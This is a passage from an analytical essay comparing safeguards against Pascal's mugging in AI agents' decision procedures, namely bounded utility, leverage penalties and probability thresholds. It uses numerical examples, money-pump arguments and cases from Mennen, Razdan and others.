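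Mennen asks what it could mean to give the mugger a probability of 1/*N* when *N* is vastly larger than 10³⁰. It might mean accepting bets at those odds, but the payoffs would have to be in something whose value stays proportional to its quantity up to stakes of that size, and people who think utility is bounded deny that any such thing exists. He concludes that, at familiar stakes, the probability can only mean that the agent will keep acting as if the mugger were lying unless it sees almost impossibly strong evidence. Small bets made after the sky has opened would therefore distinguish the penalizing agent from the one with bounded utility.

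### Beliefs the agent needs elsewhere

*Pascal's Muggle* notes that probability penalties affect what an agent believes, "not just what we do". *Against Expected Utility* objects that someone could exploit an agent with an altered prior by offering it bets wherever its beliefs have to differ from reality. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the mugger is honest. After evidence favoring honesty by 10¹⁵ to one, the penalizing agent would sell the ticket for a cent, while the bounded agent would pay 99 cents for it. If the bounded agent's probability is right, the seller loses 99 cents in 999 cases out of 1,000.

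That is a bad bet only if the penalty is inaccurate, and even then it is not a sure loss. If people who open gaps in the sky almost never control 10³⁰ lives, the seller gains a cent at almost no risk. The objection therefore applies to a designer who adds the penalty just to stop muggings, but not to one who adopts it because great influence is that rare.

The damage to the agent's other beliefs may also be smaller than it looks. The agent that rejected a theory of dark energy because it implied a googolplex descendants still has to explain the telescope data. It could adopt a slightly more complicated theory that fits the same data but implies that no one can use dark energy to run computers. It would then predict next year's observations correctly and be wrong only about the distant future, though its reason for preferring the second theory would have nothing to do with physics.

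A designer could instead give the agent two sets of probabilities, penalized ones for ranking its actions and ordinary ones for predicting what will happen. Traders often do something similar when they price financial products as if losses were more likely than they believe. This makes the mathematics easier, and they don't have to use those probabilities as forecasts. But if an agent used two sets, the penalty would be part of how it values outcomes, and it would need to apply the penalty to every decision, including the choice of a successor.

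### Choosing the number

Someone has to choose how strong the safeguard is. If the safeguard is a bound on utility, this choice is a judgement about value, so no observation can correct it. Suppose the designer wants a utility function that stays roughly linear up to 10¹⁵ lives, but gives the agent *x*/(*K* + *x*), where *x* is the number of lives and *K* is only 10¹⁰. If the world is otherwise empty, the agent prefers 10¹¹ lives for certain, with a utility of 0.91, to a 50 percent chance of 10¹⁵ lives, with an expected utility of 0.5. The option it rejects has 5,000 times as many expected lives. If *K* is too high, the agent gives up lives to take gambles that the designer would have wanted it to refuse.

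*Against Expected Utility* adds that a bound is no solution for someone whose values really have no limit.

Counting only distinct lives is one way to find a limit on utility instead of choosing one. In a comment on *Pascal's Muggle*, a reader supposes that a brain has 10¹⁰ neurons, so the number of its possible states is exponential in 10¹⁰. If each neuron had two states, the brain would have about 10 to the power of 3 billion. Most of the lives in a large enough promise would have to be duplicates, and the reader isn't sure that duplicates matter much. This would limit the utility of human lives, but the limit would be far too high to stop Bostrom's mugger, who needs to promise only 10¹⁸ days. Mennen also doubts that one can draw a sharp line between the same experience and a different one. He would count further experiences for less the more they resemble existing ones.

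Diminishing returns don't protect the agent either if its utility is unbounded. The risk-averse AIs that Forethought proposed in 2026 could have logarithmic utility. Such an agent would give up 1 percent of its resources for a 10⁻¹² chance of multiplying them by 10 to the power of 5 billion. A mugger could promise that much, because the number is easy to write down.

The leverage penalty seems to leave the designer less to choose, because Hanson's counting argument says that the probability should fall in proportion to *N*. The proportion has to be exact. If the probability fell as *N* to the power of 0.9, a promise with a 10⁻¹² chance before the penalty would be worth more than a life once the mugger named more than 10¹²⁰ lives. If it fell as *N* to the power of 1.1, a promise of 10³⁰ lives would be worth only a thousandth as much as the same story about one life. A designer who merely wants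 to stop muggings, without trusting the counting argument, has no reason to choose an exponent of exactly 1 and could only arrive at it by luck.

Yudkowsky argues that an agent can't rely on the possibility that the mugger will kill 10³⁰ people to cancel the possibility that he will save them, as some people hope to do instead of using a penalty. The two would have to cancel exactly, and nothing guarantees this. If each has a probability of about 10⁻¹², each amounts to 10¹⁸ expected lives. An imbalance of one part in 10¹⁸, perhaps because the mugger said "save" and not "kill", then leaves one expected life in favour of paying.

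### When the agent's picture of the world changes

An agent's safeguard may also work differently once the agent learns it was wrong about the universe. Mennen discusses an argument that if the multiverse is vast and any agent can affect only a small part of it, a smooth utility function will be almost linear over that part. He is sympathetic to the argument but unsure that an agent's influence is so small.

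The argument implies that a bound can fail to stop the agent from paying the mugger. Suppose the agent with *K* at 10¹⁰ becomes certain that 10⁸⁰ good lives exist elsewhere. One more life and the mugger's 10¹⁸ lives are both tiny additions to that total, so the utility function is almost linear over that range. A 10⁻¹⁶ chance of 10¹⁸ lives is then worth about 100 times as much as one life, and the agent pays.

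But this happens only if the agent is certain that the universe is crowded. An extra life adds 10⁻¹⁰ to utility in a nearly empty universe and only 10⁻¹⁵⁰ in the crowded one, so even a remote possibility that the universe is nearly empty dominates the calculation. The agent would pay only if it gave that possibility a probability below about 1 in 10¹³⁸. Its protection is therefore robust, but oddly, this is because it acts as if a theory it considers almost certainly false were true.

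A leverage penalty is hard to define if the universe is infinite, because an agent can't divide a probability equally among infinitely many places. *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior* considers giving each experience a share of a fixed total instead. If the agent thinks its own share is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the mugger can control at most 10¹⁰⁰ times as much. To promise more, he has to convince the agent that its share is smaller than it thought. If the agent gives this less than a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance, it won't pay, because even control over the whole total wouldn't make up for such low odds.

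These shares could represent how much reality each experience has, or only how much the agent cares about it. The same safeguard can therefore belong to the prior or to the utility function. But Mennen points out that if the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, there may be no natural way to assign the shares.

### Rare catastrophes and ordinary gambles

A safeguard against false promises shouldn't make an agent ignore real dangers. Suppose there are 10¹⁰ people and an asteroid has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing them all. The table shows how many lives different agents would give up to prevent the impact.

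| Agent | Lives it would give up |
|---|---|
| Values lives linearly, with no safeguard | 100 |
| Has a leverage penalty and accepts the astronomers' figure | 100 |
| Has utility *x*/(*K* + *x*), with *K* at 10¹⁰ | 200 |
| Ignores chances below one in a million | 0 |

The bounded agent gives up more than the linear one because it counts the loss of all 10¹⁰ people as more than 10¹⁰ times as bad as the loss of one of them. The leverage penalty makes little difference at this scale because the prior chance of being able to decide the fates of 10¹⁰ people is up to 1 in 100 million, which about 27 bits of evidence can overcome. The agent with the threshold does nothing, and it won't pay for telescopes because the chance that they would find an incoming asteroid is also below the threshold.

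A bound can change an agent's choice even at ordinary odds, where the other two safeguards don't. In one of Mennen's cases, humanity must choose between a certain future as a civilization of 10¹⁰⁰ happy people and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of 10¹⁰² happy people and a 90 percent chance of immediate extinction. A linear agent takes the gamble because its expected value is ten times higher. A threshold has no effect on a 10 percent chance, and a penalty has no effect once the agent has accepted the stated odds. The bounded agent with *K* = 10¹⁰ refuses the gamble because it values the gamble at 0.1 and the certain future at almost 1.

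Some commenters would instead have a linear agent count extinction as a great harm in itself. Mennen answers that any fixed harm becomes negligible if the populations are large enough. Another commenter would tentatively take the gamble. A designer who agrees with that commenter shouldn't use a low bound, even though such a bound would stop every mugger.

### Screening out what is less likely than a breakdown

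*Bounding the Long Tail*, an undated preprint by Razdan, puts the main safeguard in the decision procedure. The agent discards any outcome whose probability is below a threshold ε. This threshold must be at least the probability that the agent's own reasoning has failed, for example through a hardware fault, corrupted software or deception. Engineers could estimate that probability from component failure rates, and Razdan suggests that it might be 10⁻¹⁰ or less for a well-designed AI. Razdan calls a bound on utility "optional but recommended".

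This gives the threshold a basis independent of the stakes, which most versions lack. Razdan defends it by arguing that if a hypothesis is less likely than a breakdown, a breakdown will always be the better explanation of any evidence for the hypothesis, so no evidence can make the hypothesis more likely than a breakdown. But this isn't true in general. *Pascal's Muggle* points out that someone who flips a coin 20 times and records the results ends up believing something that had odds of a million to one against it. With 40 flips, the odds are about a trillion to one, so any particular sequence is a hundred times less likely than Razdan's breakdown. The agent should still believe what it sees, because a breakdown might produce any sequence and so explains this one no better than chance does.

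Razdan's argument works only when the evidence would be about as likely under a breakdown as under the hypothesis. That may be true of seeing a gap in the sky. One of Mennen's commenters thinks a stroke would be more likely than real magic in that situation, but still recommends deciding in advance to pay the mugger and call an ambulance. If the promise is large and the price is $5, an agent with unbounded utility can't ignore an explanation just because another is more likely.

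Another commenter argues similarly for a cutoff, saying that it makes no sense to consider probabilities far below the chance of being struck by lightning before one has finished deciding. But if the chance of a lightning strike or a breakdown is the same whichever option the agent takes, it lowers the value of every option in the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged.

Tying the threshold to reliability can also weaken the protection when agents act as a group. Razdan suggests that a committee could safely consider smaller probabilities than its members, because a majority is less likely to fail than one agent. If three agents fail independently with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ each, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. Each member alone would ignore Bostrom's mugger, whose chance of being honest is 10⁻¹⁶. A committee that used the lower threshold would count that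 chance and, without a bound on utility, would pay. In practice, copies of one program would often fail together, so the committee's threshold should be higher than 3 × 10⁻²⁰, but any improvement in reliability would still lower the threshold and so weaken the protection.

### Does the screen prevent exploitation?

Razdan describes an exploiter who can make an agent prefer any outcome B to any better outcome A by attaching an improbable but enormous reward to B, and compares this to rewriting the agent's utility function. The comparison is too strong, because the agent still ranks final outcomes as it did before and is choosing a gamble it prefers. Screening stops the exploiter if the reward's probability is below ε. If the probability is slightly above ε, there is no limit to what the agent will give up for a large enough reward. With ε at 10⁻¹⁰, a 10⁻⁹ chance of 10¹² units is worth 1,000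 units to the agent.

The preprint leaves sequences of choices to future work, and its claim to prevent exploitation fails for them. The pump with the X and Y contracts works on Razdan's agent if the prizes are larger. Let X be a 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ chance of 10¹¹ units, worth 20 units, and let Y be 10 units for certain. If each prize depends on an event with a 25 percent probability, the chance of winning through X falls to 5 × 10⁻¹¹, and the agent discards it. The agent therefore pays 1 unit to prevent a later exchange of Y for X that it could simply have declined.

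Razdan's suggestion that the agent adjust ε when it meets many deceivers gives a dealer another way to exploit it. Suppose ε is 10⁻¹⁰ and the dealer charges the agent 5 units for a ticket that has a 10⁻⁹ chance of paying 10¹⁰. The dealer then makes several clumsy attempts at fraud, and the agent raises ε to 10⁻⁸. The ticket is now worthless to the agent, so the dealer can buy it back for almost nothing. This isn't a strict money pump if the agent didn't know the dealer's plan, but the dealer needs no false evidence about the ticket and only has to know how the agent reacts to suspicious offers.

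Razdan replies that most catastrophes are far more likely than a breakdown, and that specialists can analyse the rest separately with a different threshold. With ε at 10⁻¹⁰, the agent would count the asteroid. But a designer who raised ε to one in a million to stop more muggers would have to rely on the specialists, who might then recommend spending on a danger that the agent valued at zero.

### Combining safeguards

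*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* divides the mugging into a flaw in the agent's beliefs and the question of how to treat unlikely events with high payoffs. This might suggest using a separate safeguard for each problem. The promise of 10³⁰ lives, again with a cap of 1 and ε at 10⁻¹⁰, shows what happens when a designer combines the two safeguards.

| Safeguards | Value before the evidence | Value after evidence of 10¹⁵ to 1 |
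|---|---|---|
| Bound | 10⁻¹² | about 1 |
| Leverage penalty | 10⁻¹² | 1,000 |
| Bound and leverage penalty | 10⁻⁴² | 10⁻²⁷ |
| Leverage penalty and threshold | 0 | 0 |
| Bound and threshold | 0 | about 1 |

An agent with both a utility bound and a leverage penalty discounts for the size of the promise twice. With the penalty alone, it can disbelieve the mugger and still respond to strong evidence, because it multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous stake. The bound removes the enormous stake, so the agent behaves like Pascal's Muggle again. If Hanson's counting argument is correct, the agent should accept its conclusion whatever it values, and 10⁻²⁷ is the right answer. But a designer who adds the penalty as an extra precaution makes the agent almost unable to respond to evidence about large numbers of lives.

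Adding a threshold to a leverage penalty causes the same problem, since the agent discards the tiny probability before multiplying it by anything. The threshold also makes the agent vulnerable to the pump with the X and Y contracts, which doesn't work on an agent with the penalty alone.

A bound and a threshold work better together, because the bound limits the loss the threshold can cause. Suppose the best and worst possible outcomes differ by *B* units, and the agent uses tail discounting, cutting off a probability of ε at each end. Each option's value then differs from its expected utility by at most ε*B*, so the agent never pays more than 4ε*B* in the pump with the Y contract. With ε at 10⁻¹⁰ and *B* at a million, that is 0.0004 units. The simplest form of discounting gives no such guarantee, because it can discard outcomes whose combined probability is high.

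The threshold adds little protection in return. An agent with this bound already refuses to give up a unit for any chance below 1/*B*, since no prize is worth more than *B*. If ε is below 1/*B*, the threshold removes only chances that the agent wouldn't have given up a unit for. If ε is above 1/*B*, the agent ignores some chances that are worth more than a unit, and a pump can make it lose about that much. The remaining advantage is that the agent doesn't need to calculate very small probabilities accurately. Razdan considers the threshold easier to compute with than a bound, and this could justify a very low ε for an agent with limited computing power.

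A bound on utility works well with an ordinary complexity penalty, which doesn't depend on how many people the agent could affect if a hypothesis were true. Expected utilities then stay finite without a leverage penalty, and the agent can learn from a gap in the sky or a new theory of dark energy. But the bound still makes the agent's choices depend on lives it can't affect, and the designer still has to choose *K* without any evidence that could reveal a mistake.
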